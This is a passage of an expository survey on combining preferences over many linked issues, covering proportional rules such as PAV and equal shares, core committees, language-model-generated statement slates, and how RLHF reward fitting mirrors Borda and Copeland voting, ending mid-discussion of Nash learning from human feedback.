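Lexicographic preference trees are easier to combine under some rules. *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*, by Lang, Mengin and Xia, studies how to vote with them. One possible rule has each voter approve the best quarter of all outcomes. With binary issues, an outcome is in a voter's top quarter exactly when it has the preferred value on the most important issue and on the next most important issue given that value. With 30 issues, these two conditions describe about 268 million outcomes without listing them.

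The traveller who puts the city first and then a hotel approves "city and hotel". Suppose a second traveller approves "city and campsite", and a third approves "campsite and summer". No trip satisfies all three, but a summer trip to a campsite in the city satisfies two. Finding an outcome that satisfies as many voters as possible is a maximum-satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, but researchers have developed efficient solvers for it.

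This rule is weak because each ballot uses only two issues. Three voters can mention at most six of 30 issues, which leaves at least 24 undecided. The group would need a finer rule or a good way to break ties.

Numerical utilities can express more, and the group can add them up. If each voter's utility is a sum of small tables, the group's utility is the sum of all those tables. But the total may be harder to maximise than any voter's own utility. Suppose one voter links the main course with the wine, another links the wine with the dessert, and a third links the dessert with the main course. Each ballot is simple, but the three links together form a loop, so the fast method for tree-like groups of issues no longer applies directly to the total.

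The program can still rule out many outcomes at once. Li and Vo's *Choosing Combinatorial Social Choice by Heuristic Search* gives an example in which three voters rank the eight outcomes of three binary issues, and the group wants the outcome whose lowest ranking by any voter is as high as possible. If issue 1 is 1, one voter can get no better than their fifth choice. If it is 0, each voter could still get their first or second choice, so the program continues there. It soon finds 010, which the voters rank fourth, second and first. No voter ranks 010 below fourth, so the program can skip all four outcomes with 1 on issue 1.

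This search always finds an optimal outcome when the group judges outcomes by their total score or by the worst-off voter. For Copeland's rule and other rules based on head-to-head votes, Li and Vo claim only that the result is close to the winner.

All these numbers have to be comparable between voters. In *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), AI agents negotiate over the numbers. In one task, two agents must choose different colours from a set of three. They agree on which colour would be the worst for both to choose, but not on which of the other two would be worse. They propose tables of penalties to each other for a fixed number of rounds. If they still disagree, the program takes the average or the maximum of their penalties, which is again a choice between the total and the worst case.

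*A Constraint Opinion Model* (2025) also lets agents influence each other before they decide. Its agents have linked opinions about the size of a selection committee and whether it should include external members. The model merges these opinions into one numerical table, which can be summarized as a preference on either issue alone. Because that summary hides how the two issues depend on each other, choosing from the full table is safer.

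### Choosing a method

For a small number of issues, the main question is what voters can reasonably provide. With more issues, the group also has to decide which guarantee it can afford:

| Method | What voters provide | Finding a winner | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax approval | one favourite set | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | the smallest possible distance to the furthest voter |
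| Majority votes on pairs of outcomes | a CP-net | harder than NP | no majority is known to prefer another outcome, if a winner exists |
| Rank | a CP-net, though only the favourite counts | easy | the fewest departures from voters' favourites |
| Merged CP-net | a CP-net, possibly with cycles | a job for a SAT solver | no single change has majority support, if a winner exists |
| Approving the top quarter | the first two steps of a preference tree | NP-hard, but good solvers exist | as many voters as possible get an outcome from their top quarter |
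| Adding utilities | numbers on a common scale | NP-hard, but easy for tree-like groups of issues | the highest total, so the winner is never Pareto-dominated |

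## How can minorities get a fair share when many things are decided together?

The outcome with the highest total satisfaction can leave a large minority with nothing. Suppose ten voters must decide ten yes-or-no issues. Six want yes on every issue, and four want no. Majority voting on each issue gives the six what they want on all ten. If each voter gets one point for every decision they agree with, this outcome also has the highest total, 60 points.

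Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, consider a closer split, where 51 per cent of voters want yes on everything and 49 per cent want no. They argue that roughly 51 per cent of the decisions should be yes. By this standard, the ten voters should decide yes on six issues and no on four. That lowers the total to 52 points, but each camp gets decisions in proportion to its size.

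### Two ways to divide ten decisions

Proportional approval voting (PAV), which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives a voter less credit for each further success. A voter who agrees with t of the decisions adds

H(t) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t

to an outcome's score, and the outcome with the highest score wins. These are some of the scores for the ten voters:

| Yes decisions | No decisions | PAV score |
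|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 17.57 |
| 7 | 3 | 22.89 |
| **6** | **4** | **23.03** |
| 5 | 5 | 22.83 |

A seventh yes would add 6 × 1/7, or about 0.86 points, but it would take away the other camp's fourth no, which is worth 4 × 1/4 = 1 point.

The method of equal shares uses imaginary money. With m issues and n voters, each voter gets m dollars and each decision costs n dollars. At every step, the rule picks the decision that its supporters can buy at the lowest price per person, and charges them for it. Supporters who can't afford the price pay what they have left, and the others cover the rest.

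In the example, each voter has $10 and each decision costs $10. The six can buy a yes for $1.67 each, while the four would need $2.50 each to buy a no. The six therefore go first, buying six decisions and running out of money. The four then buy the remaining four decisions.

Equal shares leaves at most one issue without a buyer. If two issues were left, the voters would still have 2n dollars between them. On either issue, the yes side or the no side would hold at least n dollars, which is enough to buy the decision.

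Both methods split the ten decisions six to four, but the four could still win on the issues that matter least to them.

### What a divided group can expect

Few real groups are as united as these two camps. *Proportional Representation in Practice* (2025), which uses data from Scottish council elections, notes that voters seldom form united groups large enough for the standard guarantees to require much. Skowron and Górecki therefore defined proportionality for every group, however divided. A rule is proportional in their sense if every group V of voters contains at least one who agrees with more than

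(m/2) × (|V|/n) − 1

of the decisions. We might want to drop the factor of 1/2, but no fair rule could then meet the condition. If half of the voters want yes on everything and half want no, a fair outcome gives everyone m/2 decisions. So even the group of all voters contains nobody who gets more than that.

PAV and equal shares are both proportional in this sense. Skowron and Górecki also proved guarantees for the average number of decisions that a group's members agree with. With 100 issues, a group of 40 per cent of the voters is guaranteed an average of more than 19 under PAV and more than 12 under equal shares. PAV's guarantee rises to more than 29 if all the group's members want the same answer on at least 40 issues. These are worst cases, but a united 40 per cent facing a united 60 per cent would agree with 40 decisions.

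### Committees that no group wants to leave

Researchers first developed both rules for electing committees. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the committee W has k seats. With n voters, a group of n/k is large enough to deserve one seat. Justified representation, as Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, explain it, requires that if a large enough group all approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves someone on the committee. If Aᵢ is the set of candidates that voter i approves, there must be no group S with

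|S| ≥ n/k, a candidate who is in Aᵢ for every i in S, and Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for every i in S.

PAV always satisfies this. Suppose there were such a group, and add its shared candidate to the committee. Every member of the group now has a first approved member, so the score rises by at least n/k. The committee now has k + 1 members, so one must be removed. If a voter approves t of them, removing any one of those t lowers that voter's contribution to the score by 1/t, and these t possible losses add up to 1. Across all voters, the possible losses add up to at most n, so removing some member lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1). That is less than n/k, so the swap would raise the score, and the original committee can't have been the winner.

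Justified representation is a low bar. If our ten voters elect ten people and each camp approves only its own candidates, a single seat is enough to satisfy the camp of four. The core is much more demanding. A committee is in the core if no group could use its share of the seats to make all its members better off. In symbols, there must be no group S and set of candidates T with

|S| ≥ |T| × n/k and |Aᵢ ∩ T| > |Aᵢ ∩ W| for every i in S.

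The four voters can claim four of the ten seats, so they must get at least four.

PAV can miss the core, as Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, show with an election for eight seats:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 and 4 | E, F, G, H, I, J |

PAV may elect A, B and all six favourites of voters 3 and 4. But voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate, so they can claim four of the eight seats and object that A, B, C and D would give each of them three approved members instead of two. Electing C instead of J gives the same PAV score, 7.9, and removes the objection, because voter 1 then has nothing more to gain. For up to eight seats, one of the tied PAV winners is always in the core, but this isn't true for larger committees.

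Researchers had been trying since 2017 to determine whether there is always a committee in the core. In December 2025, *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) still described this as a major open problem. In May 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that there is always such a committee if the voters cast at most seven different ballots. In September, the same three researchers proved it for all elections. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with them, although they had set out to find only an approximate solution. The theorem also has a computer-checked proof in the language Lean.

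The proof uses payments again. Each voter has one unit of money to divide between approved committee members and a reserve. Let q = n/k. A committee is in the core if the voters can divide their money so that

- no voter pays any member more than the voter keeps in reserve,
- no member receives more than q, and
- the supporters of any losing candidate have less than q in reserve between them.

To see why, suppose that a group S could afford a set T that every voter in S prefers. Let each of these voters keep paying the old members they approve who are also in T, and offer their whole reserve to each newcomer they approve. Each voter gains at least one more approved newcomer than they lose approved old members, and no old payment was larger than the reserve, so each voter's payments and offers add up to at least one unit. The group's total is therefore at least |S|. But old members receive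 at most q each and newcomers less than q, so the total is below q × |T|. Hence |S| < q × |T|, which contradicts the assumption that S could afford T.

The remaining step is to find a committee with such payments. Becker and colleagues score each committee by how evenly its voters can divide their money while meeting the first two conditions. If the third condition fails, adding the losing candidate raises the score by at least q, and removing some member then lowers it by at most n/(k + 1), as in the argument for PAV. A committee with the highest score can't be improved by such a swap, so it meets all three conditions. Finding that committee is NP-hard, but a program can instead start from any committee and keep making swaps that raise the score by at least a certain amount. This reaches a core committee in polynomial time.

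### Sharing a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on projects with different costs. Suppose a town has a million euros and 10,000 residents, of whom 6,000 live in the north and 4,000 in the south. If everyone votes for projects in their own part of town and the projects with the most votes win, the north can spend the whole budget. The method of equal shares gives each resident control of 100 euros. If all 4,000 southerners support a playground that costs 200,000 euros, they each pay 50 euros, so the south can afford two projects of that size.

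Halpern and colleagues note that organisers in Poland and Switzerland have used equal shares for this purpose. The method can leave money unspent when no remaining project's supporters have enough left to pay for it, so organisers need a way to spend the rest.

### Issues that depend on each other

So far, voters' preferences on one issue haven't depended on what is decided on the others. Brill, Markakis and colleagues extend both rules to conditional ballots, which allow such dependence, in *Proportionality Guarantees in Elections with Interdependent Issues*. In their example, a municipality must choose a district for each of three projects: a park, a pedestrian area and a community centre. One voter is worried about traffic and wants the community centre only in a district that also gets the pedestrian area. Another doesn't want any two projects in the same district.

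For each voter, conditional PAV counts the issues on which the outcome satisfies that voter's conditions and scores them as before. Conditional equal shares lets voters buy several linked decisions at once, at n dollars per issue. This rule can be hard to compute because there may be many combinations to consider.

Linked issues also reduce the satisfaction that any rule can guarantee. Suppose four friends plan 20 dinners and choose fish or meat and white or red wine for each, which makes 40 issues. Each friend wants a different one of the four combinations and is dissatisfied with both the food and the wine if any other is served. The fairest plan serves each friend's combination on five evenings, so each friend is satisfied on only 10 of the 40 issues. With 40 independent yes-or-no issues, a fair plan could satisfy each friend on half of them.

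In general, if each issue has d possible values and is linked to up to Δ others, the best guarantee for a group is probably about 1/d^(Δ+1) of its proportional share. For ten yes-or-no issues that all depend on each other, this is 1/1,024 of that share. Brill and colleagues proved guarantees for both rules only under extra restrictions on the ballots. These restrictions differ, so neither rule is clearly better.

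### Forbidden combinations

Some outcomes may be impossible or against the rules. *Using Database Dependencies to Constrain Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Yona and Kimelfeld, 2025) gives the example of a conference committee that may not include both a researcher and their adviser. Such rules can make it hard to compute the winner even under simple approval voting. If no two members may share an affiliation and each candidate has only one, finding the legal committee with the most approvals is easy. If candidates can have several affiliations, it is NP-complete even to decide whether a legal committee exists.

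Forbidden combinations can also make a fair division impossible. If the ten issues from the start of this section must all have the same answer, one camp gets everything. In *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024) found that an outcome satisfying versions of justified representation is guaranteed to exist only for restricted kinds of linked issues. For a wider class, they obtained approximate guarantees.

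PAV's guarantees depend on a property from combinatorics. Call a set of candidates allowed if it is part of some legal outcome. The allowed sets form a matroid if, whenever one allowed set is smaller than another, we can add some member of the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set. Committees of a fixed size and independent issues have this property, but budgets don't. If a town can afford either one expensive project or two cheap ones, it can't add a cheap project to the expensive one. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023) proves that PAV satisfies a strong version of justified representation whenever the allowed sets form a matroid. For every other kind of constraint, there is an election in which PAV fails even a weaker version.

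Those results are for approval ballots. In November 2026, Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron (2026), in *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots*, presented the first rule with such guarantees for rankings. They began by asking what a group can fairly claim when its candidates may exclude other people's. Suppose the members of S all rank the candidates in X above all others. They deserve ℓ candidates in an outcome W if, for every part T of W, either some ℓ candidates from X are compatible with T, or

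|S|/n > ℓ/(|T| + ℓ).

This applies to the ten issues if we treat yes and no on each issue as two candidates, exactly one of whom must win. Suppose the outcome is ten yeses. The four voters who want no deserve four decisions. If T contains six or fewer yeses, there is room for four noes, and if it contains seven or more, the inequality holds because 4/10 is greater than 4/11. They don't deserve five, because six yeses leave no room for five noes and 4/10 is less than 5/11. If all ten answers must be the same, they deserve none, because a single yes excludes every no and 4/10 is less than 1/2.

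Kwacz and colleagues show that a voting rule can fail minorities if it handles the constraints only at the end, by making a proportional ranking of all the candidates and then going down it, skipping any that no longer fit. With a 51 to 49 split, a proportional ranking would alternate between the camps: yes on issue 1, no on issue 1, yes on issue 2, no on issue 2, and so on. Every yes comes just before the no on the same issue and excludes it, so 49 per cent of the voters get nothing.

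Their rule extends solid coalition refinement (SCR) and checks the constraints at every step. It finds the group with the strongest claim, then narrows down that group's top candidates until one remains, which it adds. A group's claim is its size divided by one more than the number of acceptable candidates it already has. In the example, the claims start at 6 and 4, so the first decision is a yes. The larger camp's claim then falls to 6/2 = 3, below the smaller camp's 4, so the next decision is a no on a different issue. The final result is six yeses and four noes.

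SCR always gives groups what they deserve if the allowed sets form a matroid, but under every other kind of constraint it fails in at least one election. Kwacz and colleagues tested it on 1,070 Scottish local elections, without extra constraints. Only 13 per cent of the ballots ranked all the candidates. On average, SCR's committees reached 97 per cent of the highest possible Borda score, and a version that ignores unranked candidates was about as fair as the best existing rules or slightly fairer. SCR is less suitable for approval ballots. When the researchers converted real participatory budgeting votes into committee elections, equal shares and a step-by-step version of PAV did better than SCR on total approvals, especially in large elections.

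### Choosing among texts that nobody has written yet

All these rules need a list of candidates, or at least of issues. On the online platform Polis, the candidates are opinions on a policy question, and participants submit their own and vote on each other's. A committee rule can then choose a representative set of these opinions, but the best statement for the group may be one that nobody submitted.

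Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new statements and to predict how people would rate them. Their process for choosing five statements to represent 100 people works like this:

1. The model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. The model predicts how each remaining person would rate it, and the process assigns it to the 20 with the highest ratings.
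3. Those 20 people leave the pool, and the process repeats until there are five statements.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, the slate satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, which means that no 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statement below it. Suppose there were 20 such people and the level was 5. When the process assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still in the pool, so a statement existed that 20 people would rate at 5 or more. The model must have found one at least as good, so everyone assigned to it rates it at 5 or more, which contradicts the assumption that the first person rates it below 5.

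The first step requires the model to consider everyone's opinions at once, which may not be possible with a large population. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model can consider only an eighth of the people at a time, the number of requests needed can grow exponentially with the population. Their proof relies on strange populations in which almost any small group has a statement that only its members like. If opinions are less complicated, random samples are enough. The sample size needed for k statements grows in proportion to k⁴ and with a measure of how complicated the opinions are, but not with the size of the population. With five statements, k⁴ is 625, so sampling is useful for a country but not for a group of 100.

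In August 2024, the researchers tried the process on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents for their views and used GPT-4o to produce five statements, of which three were clearly for abortion rights and one clearly against. Another 100 residents then rated the statements from 0 to 6, and the researchers divided them into groups of 20 to fit the statements as well as possible. The comparison is with five statements that GPT-4o wrote after reading all the answers in a single request:

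| | Full process | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People whose view it captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People who felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |

A group needs 20 people to break the guarantee, so neither slate came close to violating it. However, the researchers could check each slate for objections only against the statements on the other slate. The full process did better on every measure than a single request, which still worked quite well on this familiar topic.

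### What if the predictions are wrong?

Participants never see most of the statements the process considers, so it depends on predicted ratings, which could be wrong or biased. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions by hiding one of each participant's ratings from the model. The average error was 0.93 points on the scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The figure was still 83.3 per cent when both ratings were for the same statement, so the model wasn't just picking out popular statements. But these averages don't show whether the errors were larger for some groups, and Fish and colleagues say such biases need study before anyone uses the process for important decisions.

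The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) calculates how much errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predicted ratings are never off by more than β, and the model's statements fall short of their target rating by at most δ. The members of a large enough group could then all rate another statement θ while rating their own as low as θ − 2β − δ. No process can guarantee a smaller gap. Because β has to cover the largest error, a single prediction that is off by three points on a scale from 0 to 6 leaves no guarantee. In simulations with random errors, the results were much better than this worst case.

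Boehmer and colleagues also built a version called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person and a word limit for the whole slate. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions from residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. These are the average ratings from 1 to 6:

| Texts | PROSE | Best of four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 |
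| Birth control reviews, mainly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Bowling Green suggestions | 3.54 | 3.06 |

The difference for obesity drugs could easily be due to chance. More importantly, a language model gave all these ratings. Its prompt was different from the one PROSE used to choose statements, but the ratings and the choices could still be wrong about what people want in the same ways. The abortion study is better evidence because real people rated the final statements.

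Newer models may predict ratings more accurately than GPT-4o, but participants can also check the result. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the finished slate and on each other's statements, and adopt the slate only if no statement reveals a large enough group with a shared objection. This would detect a neglected minority if one of its members had written a statement the others support.

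### Voting on principles for AI systems

The same methods could help the public choose written principles for AI systems. According to Boehmer and colleagues, an earlier pilot produced five statements representing US views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies many other decisions the public could have input on, such as whether to build a system at all, which data to use and what to train it for. The paper connects these decisions to known voting problems, including committee elections, but doesn't report any votes.

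A slate that portrays public opinion can contain contradictory statements, but a chatbot can't follow contradictory principles in the same conversation, so a vote on principles has to forbid some combinations. If each principle contradicts at most one other, the allowed sets form a matroid, and the guarantees for PAV and SCR apply. The guarantees no longer apply if one principle contradicts two others that are compatible with each other.

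## Which voting rule is at work when a language model is trained on human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is already a kind of indirect vote on how chatbots should behave. Developers ask people which of two responses is better and train the language model on the answers. This combines conflicting preferences into a single ranking, which in the simplest case is the same ranking the Borda count would produce.

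### From comparisons to a trained model

The training has three steps:

1. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and people called annotators compare them two at a time.
2. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons.
3. They train the language model to write responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer response x to response y with probability

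σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95 per cent of the time. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

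Responses form a combinatorial domain, with each position in the text as an issue and each word as a value. If a response has 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^400 possible responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) includes training on human comparisons among the modern systems that combine preferences over combinatorial spaces. Separate votes on each word would not work, because nobody can say what the ninth word should be without knowing the first eight. So annotators compare a few complete responses, and the reward model extends their preferences to all the others. The reward model serves as a compact preference language, except that developers learn the description of people's preferences from examples instead of asking people to state it.

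### Why the rewards follow Borda's rule

To see which voting rule this is, suppose there is one prompt with a short list of responses, and each response can have any reward. Annotators compare all pairs equally often, and p(x, y) is the share who prefer x to y. The fit then minimises

L(r) = − the sum of p(x, y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all ordered pairs of different responses.

If we raise r(x) slightly, the terms that involve x and y change at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y). This is the predicted share of annotators who prefer x, minus the actual share. At the minimum, these errors must cancel out for each response x:

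the sum of p(x, y) over all other y = the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all other y.

The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. Now add 1/2 to both sides. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the right side becomes f(r(x)), where

f(t) = the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all responses y, including x.

The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

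In the five-voter election, three voters rank a over b over c and two rank b over c over a. The Borda scores divided by five are 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c. If we set a's reward to 0, the fit gives b a reward of about 0.31 and c about −1.24. The fitted probabilities that a beats b and that a beats c are then σ(−0.31) ≈ 0.42 and σ(1.24) ≈ 0.78, which add up to a's 1.2.

So b gets the highest reward, although 60 per cent of the voters prefer a to b. The fitted model wrongly predicts that 58 per cent prefer b to a, because it has only one number for each response and has to fit three comparisons.

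As in the Borda count, b comes first only because c is on the list. Here, c is on the list because the language model happened to write it, not because someone nominated it, as in an election. When some responses appear more often than others, a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn one, so the ranking depends on what the model tends to write.

The third training step can magnify small differences in reward. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving response y is proportional to

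(the original model's probability of y) × e^(β × r(y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give a, b or c. With β = 1, the trained model gives b 51 per cent of the time, a 38 per cent and c 11 per cent. With β = 10, it gives b over 95 per cent of the time.

Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda's rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Whether that is good depends on the question. The rule may suit medical advice better than poetry, where its critics would expect bland results.

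### When only one person labels each comparison

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training works so well, even though it can rank a Condorcet winner second, because developers usually pay only one annotator to label each comparison. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, each p(x, y) is 0 or 1. A response's Borda score is then its number of wins, and the rewards follow Copeland's rule. A response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, and if the labels form a ranking, the rewards put the responses in the same order.

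But each of these comparisons has only one label, so the "majority" is a single voter's choice. Suppose a voter drawn at random from the five-voter election labels each of the three pairs, with a separate draw for each pair. Then a wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. Since b always beats c, b wins both its comparisons 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. So b is more likely than a to come first, even though a is the Condorcet winner among the voters. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, which mixes labels from different people and brings back the averages that lead to Borda's rule. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour of one-label training "largely incidental".

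They recommend that developers who do collect several labels for each comparison replace them with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. This turns Borda's rule into Copeland's, so a now comes first in the five-voter election. The developers also need a small penalty on large rewards, because here the fit would otherwise keep improving as the gaps between rewards grew. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already use majority labels, but mainly to remove noise.

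### Paraphrases count as extra candidates

A language model can easily write the same answer in several ways. Suppose the list contains four versions of a, along with b and c. Each version of a beats each of the other three half the time and beats b and c 60 per cent of the time, for a total of 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6, or 2.7. The total for b is 4 × 0.4 + 1, or 2.6. So a now has a higher reward than b, although no annotator has changed their mind.

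*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble others. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response on the list. The four versions of a then share the weight that a single version would have. If a, b and c represent equally large parts of the space, b ranks first again. The method prevents paraphrases from changing the result, but the result can still differ from the majority's preference.

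In a test of this method, GPT-4o mini generated the responses, and a language model simulated annotators with different tastes. Adding near-duplicates considerably changed the standard rewards for answers about art and romance but hardly changed the weighted rewards. Real annotators might react to small differences in wording that the simulated ones ignored. Developers also have to decide how to measure similarity. A program may treat two recipes as near-duplicates if they differ only in whether they contain peanuts, although that difference matters to someone with an allergy.

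### Reversing a unanimous preference

So far, each response could have its own reward. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates the reward from features of the text. The simplest version is linear:

r(y) = θ₁ × (feature 1 of y) + θ₂ × (feature 2 of y) + …

The weights θ apply to all responses, so a comparison between two responses also affects the rewards of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that such a model can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. The following example has the same structure as a simplified version by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Three annotators compare four responses. Two of them always prefer the more accurate response, and the third always prefers the shorter one:

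| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 51 | 71 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 52 | 50 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 90 | 49 | 0.87 |

All three annotators prefer response 2 to response 1 because it is both more accurate and shorter. Yet the best-fitting linear reward gives response 2 a slightly lower score than response 1. This is because response 3, which is barely more accurate than either but much longer, beats both by two votes to one. Accounting for these wins by accuracy alone would require a large weight on accuracy, which would make response 4 win by far more than two to one. The best fit therefore attributes the wins mostly to length. Its weights are about 0.010 per point of accuracy and −0.022 per point of brevity, so a response that gains a point on both loses reward.

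If the rewards were unrestricted, the fitted ranking couldn't violate unanimity, because Borda's rule respects it. Ge and colleagues showed that the problem affects a large family of fitting methods. Majority labels don't solve it, because no rule that produces a linear reward from majority preferences alone can always respect unanimity.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that this failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. A response that is better by every principle could then still get a lower reward. Thousands of annotators are rarely unanimous, so the failure may seem unimportant when they are the voters.

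### Repairs and their costs

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that produces a linear reward without this flaw. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it goes through the remaining responses in order of their Copeland scores and takes the first one that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule also follows the majority on every pair whenever some linear reward can do so. But it assumes that each annotator's own ranking follows a linear reward.

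This rule ranks the four responses in the table by accuracy. The ranking respects unanimity, but the annotator who likes short responses no longer has any influence on the other comparisons. If two more such annotators joined, the rule would rank the responses entirely by brevity. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore doubt that following the majority on every pair is always desirable, and suggest that a compromise between the two groups may be better.

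They also tested two other ways to protect unanimous preferences. The first, making the reward function more flexible, didn't work for polynomials of any fixed degree or for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed size and suitably bounded weights. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models, can fail too.

The second was to change the data. If the differences between the compared responses point evenly in all directions and all have the same length, a linear reward always respects unanimity. In the table, most gains in accuracy come with a large loss of brevity, so the differences are far from even. Developers can rescale the lengths, but balancing the directions may require new comparisons. Even balanced data doesn't guarantee that the reward agrees with the majority.

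Sometimes no linear reward can satisfy all the required preferences. Suppose responses a, b and c have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, and everyone ranks b over c over a. A linear reward can only rise or fall with the feature, so it can't put b, the middle response, first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an exact test. For each required preference, the test subtracts the features of the worse response from those of the better one. A linear reward can satisfy all the preferences unless some weighted sum of these differences is zero, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. Here the differences are 1 − 2 = −1 for b over c and 2 − 0 = 2 for c over a, and twice the first plus the second is zero.

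When the test fails, their method adds a correction to each response's reward. It searches for feature weights that need only small corrections and that get few required preferences wrong when used alone. The developers then use only the feature weights, since a new response has no correction.

Nasipuri and colleagues tried this on rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements. A standard linear fit reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of other majority preferences. Their method reversed 0.4 and 1.7 per cent, respectively. Both methods were tested on the same rankings they were fitted to, so these figures don't show how well either would rank new statements.

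More features allow a linear reward to satisfy more preferences, but they don't help with majority cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and the other from forcing inconsistent majorities into a single score. If three responses form a cycle but the features can't tell two of them apart, the cycle is hidden. Better features expose it, so the error from failing to distinguish responses shrinks and the error from inconsistent majorities grows.

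In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Extra features can't worsen the best possible fit of a sufficiently flexible reward model, because the model can leave them unused. Any increase in total error as features are added must therefore come from the training or from limits on the reward function.

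### Choosing a lottery instead of a score

A language model doesn't need a single best response to each prompt, because it can give different responses at different times. This allows a way of handling cycles that most elections can't use. Suppose 20 annotators rank three responses:

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | a | b | c |
| 5 | b | c | a |
| 4 | c | a | b |
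| 4 | c | b | a |

Of 20 people, 11 prefer a to b, 12 prefer b to c, and 13 prefer c to a. The majority margin of x over y is the share who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x, so the margins are 0.1 for a over b, 0.2 for b over c, and 0.3 for c over a.

A lottery gives each response a probability. It is a maximal lottery if its average margin is at least zero against every response, so that no alternative beats it on average. Let the probabilities be A, B and C. In this cycle, all three average margins must be exactly zero:

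- Against a: 0.3 × C − 0.1 × B = 0, so B = 3C.
- Against b: 0.1 × A − 0.2 × C = 0, so A = 2C.
- Against c: 0.2 × B − 0.3 × A = 0, which then holds automatically.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the lottery gives a with probability 1/3, b with 1/2 and c with 1/6. Only the ratios of the margins matter, so margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same lottery. Annotators who each have a consistent ranking could not produce these margins, because their margins in a three-way cycle add up to at most 1. By contrast, a Bradley–Terry fit would give b and c equal rewards, although b beats c by twelve to eight.

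If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the five-voter election, it gives a every time.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole language models. It drops the reward model and instead learns to predict which of any two responses people would prefer. It then looks for a model π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π's response beats π′'s response).

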